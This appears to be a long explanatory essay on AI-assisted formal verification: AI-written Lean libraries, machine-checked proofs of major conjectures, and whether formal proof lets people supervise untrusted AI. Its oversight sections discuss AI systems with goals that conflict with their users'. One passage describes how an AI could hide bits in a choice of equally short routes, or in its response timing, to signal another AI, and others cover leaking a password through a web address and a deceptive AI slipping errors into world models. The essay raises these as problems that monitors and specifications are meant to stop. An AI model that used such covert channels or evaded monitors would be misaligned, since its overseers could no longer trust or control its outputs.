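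Before writing the skill, Antoneac and colleagues had Claude verify a doubly linked list, in which each item points to the one before it and the one after it. Such lists are hard to verify because the pointers in both directions must always agree. Claude's proof at first relied on 75 `assume` statements, and the number fell to 11 over four rounds of work. Verus then reported 45 successful checks and no errors, but the proof still used the 11 assumptions in place of a full proof that following the pointers gives the items in the intended order.

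Claude sometimes reasoned for a couple of hours, and the user had to point out things it had left out. The researchers' first attempt, written by hand, had only 9 `assume` statements, but they were trying to prove much less. The number of assumptions is therefore meaningful only alongside the specification.

Antoneac and colleagues turned what they had learned into a skill, and they conclude that an agent using it can write strong specifications with few unproved assumptions. The skill covers only one kind of data structure, so it is an early step towards routine verification. Agents' general ability with Verus may be less of a problem. The paper cites a test of models from 2025 on 849 proof tasks from eight real projects, in which the best combination of model and agent solved over 80%.

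An agent can use a skill to pick up an expert's habits, such as looking for leftover assumptions, but not to find out whether a shop's discount was intentional. Teams will therefore probably find skills most useful for code whose purpose rarely changes.

### The computing cost

Agents need a lot of computing power partly because of how they write proofs. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, describes an agent that tended to write a whole proof, read the errors and then fix them. Spiwack saw the same pattern. Each round uses tokens and makes the proof assistant process the code again. Armstrong runs twelve agents this way at once, which requires a server with many processors, and one or two large projects can still overload it.

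Readers who want to recheck a result have to build it only once, which is usually much easier. After one round of optimization, a full build of Lean Pool took about 27 minutes on a cloud machine and used about 20 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer has. The archive now has 3.2 million lines. Anthropic's Fermat proof is about four times as long, and Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in it, on top of 8,312 in Mathlib. Buzzard could compile the proof only on a borrowed 500-gigabyte machine, so although anyone can check it in principle, few people own a suitable computer.

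### Who will maintain millions of unread lines?

AI has already written more Lean code than people have. Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. According to Ilin's comparison of the two projects, people plan what Tau Ceti should contain, while AI writes, reviews and repairs the mathematics. Mathlib accepts code written with AI, but contributors must disclose this and be able to explain and justify the code, which people review.

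*Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) argues that AI is ready to build a formal library of all known mathematics. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven experienced Lean users, supports the goal but argues that a rushed effort could do lasting damage. Its main objection is that a formalization "is not worth much if nobody uses it". When the company Math Inc. produced its proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions, the original team threw the code away because they found cleaning it up more trouble than starting again. They still used plenty of AI for the replacement.

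That code dates from February, and Taylor says that the quality of AI-written Lean has improved dramatically since then. But Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, found clear differences in November between four AI-written libraries and three that people had reviewed:

| | Reviewed by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts proved inside a longer proof, per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 |
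| Length of the median proof, in tokens | 10–17 | 22–49 |
| Definitions and theorems marked private | 1–4% | 14–37% |

If an author proves a fact inside a longer proof, other proofs can't cite it. If five proofs need the same fact and each proves it internally, an update that breaks the argument will require five repairs instead of one. Other files also can't use private definitions and theorems, which make up more than a third of one AI-written library.

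AI authorship may not explain all of this. One-off proofs that the Mathlib community keeps outside the main library also contain many internal facts, 0.89 per theorem, so part of the difference may come from writing code for a single purpose. But only 3.3% of the definitions and theorems in that collection are private. Asher's study found these weaknesses even though he favours formalizing everything now.

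A shared library can reasonably accept proofs that no one has read, because anyone who uses a theorem depends only on its statement, and an agent can later replace a clumsy proof without affecting other files. People need to check definitions more carefully, since a mistake in one changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. In the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 of 250,000 lines held the definitions that mattered. If the same share applied to all of Tau Ceti, people would have to read about 146,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, that would take about 1,500 hours, which is less than one working year, compared with 36 working years for the whole library.

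## Does a checked proof help people understand?

People can use a library of theorems without reading its proofs, but they learn only that the theorems are true, not why. How much this matters depends on what they want from mathematics. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to know why four colours are enough, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

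In the 1970s, Thurston proved a series of theorems about foliations faster than he explained them. Foliations divide a space into layers, rather like the pages of a book. His papers assumed background that few outsiders had. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, although he thought it still had many interesting questions.

Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Someone who only uses a theorem often needs only that reliability. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number n is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed that, under this assumption, running the test with each whole number up to 2(ln n)² is enough, which is fewer than a million runs for a 300-digit number. In November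 2026, an AI-assisted proof removed the need for this assumption. A programmer can now rely on Miller's test without reading the proof, but a mathematician who hopes to reuse the proof's ideas has to understand it.

### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says he will not know that OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them himself. It troubled him that people considered those problems solved on the day OpenAI released its papers.

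Friedman starts from Descartes's resolution to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. This is impractical for most questions, but mathematicians can come close because they study abstract objects. Friedman adds the mathematician David Bessis's idea that people learn mathematics by questioning and correcting their own mental pictures. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle at three points will fail, and the failure will convince them that it can meet the circle at two points at most. Lean can take over the sceptic's job of checking that every step is justified, but then the reader never makes the attempt that would have convinced them.

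Friedman's standard is too strict as a test of knowledge, because it implies that mathematicians do not know that some of their own theorems are true. They routinely cite papers they have not read, because they trust the author and the referees. Many use the classification of finite simple groups, for example, though hardly any of them have read the whole proof.

A referee's report is also weaker evidence than a successful check. It gives one expert's opinion after a reading that may have skipped steps, and the referees of the Kepler proof gave up before they had checked everything. Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck a Lean proof with an independently written checker. But as *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* stresses, they still have to trust the experts who judged that the definitions mean what they should.

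Friedman's argument about understanding is stronger. Even when nobody else has read a paper, its author has usually understood it and can answer questions, but there may be no such person for an AI-written proof. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* also warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions and results whose meaning nobody has checked. The library still compiles, but its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on.

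### What experts added to the Yang–Mills check

Quantum Yang–Mills theory is the basis of the modern theory of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades before anyone proved that it is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. Such a proof is half of a Millennium Prize problem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI took a Lean proof for the pure theory, which has no matter particles, to a committee of five experts chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem.

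On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with OpenAI's informal proof. They had finished checking this first submission by 25 November. They wrote that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

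The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A simpler example than OpenAI's of a theorem that is too weak is the statement that some quantum field theory satisfies the usual axioms. A theory of particles that never interact satisfies them, and mathematicians have long known how to construct one. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Lean's kernel would have accepted the weak theorem even if the construction had failed those tests.

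The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. No kernel can detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas. Missing credit is unfair to the people who had them, and it makes a proof harder to understand, since citations lead readers to papers that explain where an idea came from.

Some people criticised the committee for withholding the material during its review. The committee now thinks a short, fixed delay is valuable, but that physicists should settle the policy in an open discussion. Until they do, it will release whatever it receives. On 25 November it published all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed.

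### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that this function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½. If true, this would limit how irregularly the primes can be spread, because the function can also be written as a product with one factor for each prime, as Euler discovered.

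On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written version for people to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, using four tests that Buzzard had set out on Xena nine days earlier:

- **Is the statement right?** Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
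- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers accepted the exported copy.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that nanoda checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the results depend on. These checks leave very little room for doubt. Volunteers finished so quickly partly because they had a trusted statement to compare with, whereas the Yang–Mills committee had to write its own tests.

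The proof that came into doubt was the human-written one, which people could read. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo on the same day. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months studying the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

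### How much of the proof people understand

Alpöge was involved in three AI-assisted results that appeared that day, all with Lean proofs. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked them by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations for fluids was the most digested because people could read it. The Navier–Stokes proof had a broadly clear strategy but still needed a properly written paper. The Riemann proof was the least digested. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, though people could at least ask its human author for help. However, Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered all the mathematics it uses.

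Translating the Lean code into prose would not be enough for people to understand the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge had first said it was more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke.

Still, readers worked out the overall structure quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas that links the steps to the Lean code, describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate is about sums like this one:

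G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, γ is about 0.577, and Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. The first part depends on where the primes are, and the rest removes the average trend. At y = 10, the first part is about 9.11 and G is about 1.86.

Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to G. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows in proportion to yᵝ. The hard estimate is that certain weighted combinations of such sums stay below roughly √y over long ranges. A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually break this limit, because y⁰·⁶ grows faster than √y and is ten times as large at y = 10¹⁰. Therefore, no zero can have a real part above ½. The relevant zeros come in pairs symmetric around ½, so none can have a real part below ½ either.

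Explaining why the estimate is true is much harder. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation but also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved. In early December, both accounts still depended on Lean for the hardest part.

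Mathematicians were still interested in the Riemann hypothesis once they knew it was true. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

### Explaining and shortening proofs

De Moura thinks the real bottleneck in mathematics is comprehension, and that Lean can help. A reader can click on any term to see its definition and trace what each lemma depends on. An AI can also explain a formal proof in ordinary language. De Moura's example is a proof by Claude that there are infinitely many primes. It works because every prime factor of n! + 1 is larger than n. If n is 4, then n! + 1 is 25, whose only prime factor is 5.

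A reader may ask why every prime factor of n! + 1 is greater than n. The AI can explain that any prime up to n divides n!, so a prime that also divided n! + 1 would divide the difference between them, which is 1. The reader can then open the corresponding lemmas in Lean. Lean's kernel checks the lemmas but not the AI's explanation of them, so the explanation could still be wrong.

AI can also shorten a proof, and the kernel will catch any step the AI breaks. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof. According to Rubinstein, the new version has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, and six kernels accepted the compact edition. At 100 lines an hour, reading the original would take about 94 working years, while reading the readable edition would take less than two. The shortest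 proof is not necessarily the clearest, since the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

Most of the evidence that checked proofs improve understanding comes from experts who formalized their own work. De Moura describes how Tao found a mistake in one of his papers because Lean could not complete a step. Tao had assumed only that n was greater than 2, but the step needed n − 3 to be positive, which fails when n is 3. In another project, a new paper improved a constant from 12 to 11. Tao's team changed the number in the main theorem, and about 90% of the code still worked, so they could concentrate on the parts that depended on the constant. Scholze also said Lean had helped him find his way through his own proof.

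These examples are encouraging, but de Moura designed Lean, and the mathematicians already knew a lot about the arguments. Someone seeing a proof for the first time may gain less. Researchers could test this by giving one group of students a textbook proof and another a Lean proof with AI explanations, then asking both to adapt the argument to a new problem.

AI can produce explanations quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive introduction for general readers, within eight days of Alpöge's announcement. The website is good and includes a chapter on the proof, but that doesn't show that visitors learn much from it.

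### Learning to judge statements and proofs

*How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) reports that AI tools can now develop rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. Kearns and Roth, both computer scientists, used such tools to write a paper in three weeks that would normally have taken months. But they already had years of experience in deciding what was worth proving and whether an argument made sense. A student who starts out with these tools might write papers just as quickly without developing that judgment.

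Friedman says that during his training he routinely had to defend claims against his teachers' objections, even when they probably believed him. He also recalls describing a problem to a famous mathematician, who very quickly identified assumptions it would need that Friedman and his advisor had taken several months to find. He attributes this speed to years of forming mental pictures and testing them. The Yang–Mills committee needed similar expertise to see that a valid theorem was too weak. If fewer people acquire it, formal verification will become less trustworthy, because more wrong statements will go unnoticed.

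Learning to read the formal language is a smaller obstacle, at least for a mathematician like Taylor. Noticing what a specification fails to rule out, such as a sorting program that returns an empty list, takes much more practice.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Chess players can get an excellent move from a computer in seconds, but they still have to analyse positions themselves to improve. Mathematics and engineering students could practise in a similar way. A teacher could ask an AI for a plausible but slightly wrong theorem or specification, and have students look for a counterexample before they see the correct version.

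## Can formal proof help people supervise AI systems?

Nora Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while people's ability to check it has not kept pace. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for one response, in which an untrusted AI system does the work and proves that the work meets a specification. People use the work only if a checker accepts the proof.

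Von Hippel, who made the bet about a false Lean proof, argues for this approach in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. His argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems produce work faster than people can audit it.
2. Some very useful systems may have goals that conflict with those of their users, and training may not fix this.
3. People can write a formal specification of what the work must do.
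4. AI can find the proofs at a reasonable cost.
5. The checker is reliable even when the author of a proof is trying to fool it.

If all five are true, people can safely use work from a dishonest AI, at least with respect to whatever the specification covers.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a shorter letter by von Hippel, gives an example for the second. A criminal and a bank's security engineer may ask for the same help breaking into a system, and the model can't determine which of them is lying. He concludes that no useful model will ever refuse every harmful request. The fourth premise was partly a forecast, and Claude's proofs about open-source libraries have since made it much more plausible. The fifth is only roughly true, as the soundness bugs in Lean showed.

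The third premise is the weakest. In Miranda's division of labour, a person still has to check the question. Von Hippel thinks the approach will probably fail in practice without better tools for writing specifications. One reader replied that even with better tools, somebody would have to judge whether the specification was right, and von Hippel agreed.

### Code from an AI that nobody trusts

The best evidence so far is about code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified libsignal, the main implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs without human guidance. A proof was accepted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specifications. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which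 means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Reading those at 100 lines an hour would take six and a half working weeks. That is still a lot for one program, but the description of the processor can be reused for others.

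A dishonest AI could still exploit gaps in the specification or hide a message in its answer. Suppose an AI plans a delivery route and 1,024 routes are equally short. By choosing one of them, it can send 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to another AI that knows the code. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique. If the specification asks for whichever of the shortest routes comes first alphabetically, the AI can only give that route or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. One reader pointed out that the AI could still send signals through how long it takes to answer. Requiring uniqueness is also impractical for most programs, because there are many ways to write the same one. For these, Ammann suggests instead limiting how much information the choice can carry.

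Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular property-based testing tool Hypothesis, favours using AI to write verified software. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that this cannot replace safety work on general AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming conventional software at many tasks, so people will keep using general models and somebody must deal with the risks. He also thinks an AI that only answers questions can easily be turned into one that acts, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and send each answer to a robot as commands.

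Omohundro replied that people can get their problems solved without giving AI goals of its own. A powerful AI could accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. He warns that uncontrolled agents are dangerous and that even models small enough for a phone may soon be able to do harm, so he proposes building infrastructure that such agents can't subvert. His reply doesn't answer the point about competition. A company that wants AI to reply to customers' complaints can't state the task formally, so it will use a general model. Another critic rightly asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work people could check in this way.

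### An AI's effects on the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a more ambitious framework. Omohundro and Szegedy are among the co-authors. They want to limit the harm that an AI system can do outside the computer, using three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
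- The **verifier** checks that, according to the world model, the AI will meet the specification, or that the probability of failure is below some limit.

Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a 1,000-litre tank. According to the world model, the pump delivers at most 30 litres a minute and nothing else fills the tank. The safety specification is that the tank never overflows. The tank now contains 650 litres, and the AI asks to run the pump for 10 minutes. In the worst case the tank will then contain 650 + 10 × 30 = 950 litres, so the verifier approves the request. If the tank contained 750 litres, the worst case would be 1,050 litres, and the verifier would refuse.

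The model allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for some things that can't, rather than predicting how much the pump will deliver. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, and this is her main reply to people who say that no model is exact.

But the model can be wrong, just as the assumed strength of the steel could be wrong in the beam example. If a surge in pressure makes the pump deliver 40 litres a minute, the tank will overflow within 10 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

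Ammann proposes adding a monitor that compares the model with reality. After one minute the tank holds 690 litres, more than the model's maximum of 680, so the monitor hands control to a simple backup system that turns the pump off. With a backup, the verifier also doesn't have to look far ahead. If the backup takes up to a minute to stop the pump, the AI can have one more minute of control whenever the tank holds 940 litres or less. This is safe because, in the model's worst case, the level reaches 970 litres in that minute and 1,000 while the backup acts.

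Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring, but points out that a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but not a reason to reject the design.

Andrew Dickson, the other main critic, argues that the most serious threats from AI are harder to model than a tank. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one extremely simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated. Even a perfect model would need data about the initial state of the system. Mapping a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce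 about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time. AI makes proofs easier, but people need the models and specifications first, and he expects that an AI able to produce those would already be too dangerous. Finally, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and they can't tell at all if they're using a chatbot on a distant server.

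DNA synthesis machines became the test case because Omohundro and Max Tegmark had suggested making them provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which he considered wildly beyond current science. Ammann thinks a cautious version is possible. It would reject the sequence of any virus with a protein that could get it into a human cell, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies. She acknowledges that a full system of this kind is too hard for now.

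Omohundro's own version is much easier. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the machine makes only those. Proving that the machine's software follows the list requires no biology. The board can still make mistakes, and researchers have to wait for it to approve new sequences, but this is a realistic use of proof because it leaves the hard judgment to people.

Ammann also answers Dickson's other points. She expects AI to suggest parts of world models and find counterexamples, but wants people to stay in charge of those models so that a deceptive AI can't insert a mistake that benefits it. She suggests using cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular machine. These are still research topics. In May 2026, more than 100 people met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without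 unrestricted access to them.

She also accepts that the framework suits electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots. This frustrates Hatfield-Dodds, who says advocates justify the approach by the need for guarantees on advanced AI, but limit it to closed and well-understood settings when discussing whether it is feasible. He called the framework "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old. The impressive demonstrations since then have been of software, so his challenge still stands for AI in the physical world.

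Agents that act only inside a computer are a more promising case, since every action passes through software that people can control. Von Hippel suggests monitors that enforce rules about what an agent may do, and warns that permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private files and open web pages can leak a password by putting it in a web address. A monitor could block web access as soon as the agent has read a private file, and an AI could prove that the monitor always does this. Proof is well suited to cases like this, where a few well-understood quantities or permissions determine what is safe. It is poorly suited to cases where safety depends on how people react, since nobody knows how to specify formally, for example, that an email must not manipulate its reader.

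### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro thinks the critics have the argument backwards. He claims that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit any flaw. He doesn't claim that proof makes safety easy. In an online discussion, he added that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, "there is a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds".

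By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement in first-order logic has a proof from the axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. But a safety property can be true of the real machine without being true in every such structure, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has a proof. Suppose the pump never delivers more than 20 litres a minute. Running it for 12 minutes from 650 litres is safe, because the tank will then contain at most 890 litres. But the axioms allow 30 litres a minute, which would bring the total to 1,010 litres and exceed the safe limit, so the property can't be proved from them. An engineer could add the 20-litre limit as an axiom, but only measurements of the pump can show that it is true.

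Adding axioms can't close the gap completely either. For any consistent list of axioms that a computer can generate and that covers ordinary arithmetic, an engineer could write a program that searches through everything that follows from them and opens a valve if it finds a contradiction. The valve will never open, but proving this from the same axioms would amount to proving that they are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

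No engineer would build that program, and real computers have limited memory. Given an exact model of such a computer, any true safety property can in principle be proved by checking every possible state. But a controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the proof might be far too long to write down.

Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. If they can't predict how long a search will take, for instance, they can give it a time limit and a safe fallback. He acknowledges that people will have to adopt some unproved assumptions as axioms, and that a false one can invalidate the guarantee. The part of his claim that holds up is that engineers with good reasons to consider a system safe should be able to write those reasons down for others to check.

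The US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI, and presented it as a reason to continuously monitor and update AI systems.

### The inside of a model

Hatfield-Dodds's first objection was that nobody can usefully reason about a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can handle. If researchers simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, their conclusions may not apply to the real model.

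Researchers can prove things about much smaller networks, for example by tracking the range of values that each part can produce. But these ranges quickly become too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges will give a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the ranges are useless.

It is also unclear what to prove. People would like to know that a model isn't deceiving them, but deception has no agreed formal definition. One could prove that a model's probabilities for the next word are always between 0 and 1, but that wouldn't address this concern.

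Ammann and Omohundro largely accept this objection for today's large models. They propose checking a model's outputs, rather than the model itself, with a gatekeeper, a program that allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof. Von Hippel sees an advantage in this approach because the same safeguards work with any model. But formal proof currently offers almost no help to people who want to know what a model is trying to do.

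### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and Ammann now directs. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

ARIA dropped an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). By May 2026, Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient.

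It now has two parts. The first, Tooling, covers four areas:

- **Theory:** a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance.
- **Infrastructure:** ways for many AI agents to store, search and check very large proofs at the same time.
- **Interaction:** tools that help people write and audit specifications.
- **Sociotechnical integration:** fair ways to decide which risks are acceptable, and ways for organisations to rely on one another's proofs.

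The second part, Applications, starts with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams work in eight-week cycles on security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate partner then attacks each system. The attacks are a useful test of the proofs' assumptions. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first target, to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

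The programme has therefore moved towards software, where the evidence is strongest, and away from controlling advanced AI directly. One participant in the debate about Ammann's essay objected that better software security is "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, which could ruin any plan for using those models safely. Secure software would also leave a hostile AI fewer systems to break into, though it wouldn't make the AI more trustworthy.

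### Does this research make AI more capable?

A reader asked von Hippel whether his programme might backfire by making possibly misaligned agents better at writing code. He shares the worry, but replied that AI would probably become superhuman at software engineering within two years anyway, and might still be poor at formal methods by then. He would rather make it better at formal methods so that people have some chance of controlling it. He added that he might be "disastrously wrong".

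Dalrymple says he expects ARIA's work to improve AI. The agency will release its tools as open source, and he hopes that leading companies will train their models with them. He calls this a win-win because the models will get better at using the tools and because a proof is harder to fake than a passed test. Models can still exploit a weak specification, as Tan found with Dafny.

Ammann argues that verified software favours defenders, whereas an AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders equally. But trying to prove software correct also uncovers bugs, which attackers can exploit until everyone has installed the fixes.

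Von Hippel's answer has become less convincing in one respect, because AI is no longer poor at formal methods and companies now have their own reasons to improve it. Safety researchers who only make models better at proving theorems may therefore be producing gains that would mostly have happened anyway. They could do more good by working on specifications, secure checkers and monitors, which people need to supervise AI and which probably do less to make it more powerful.
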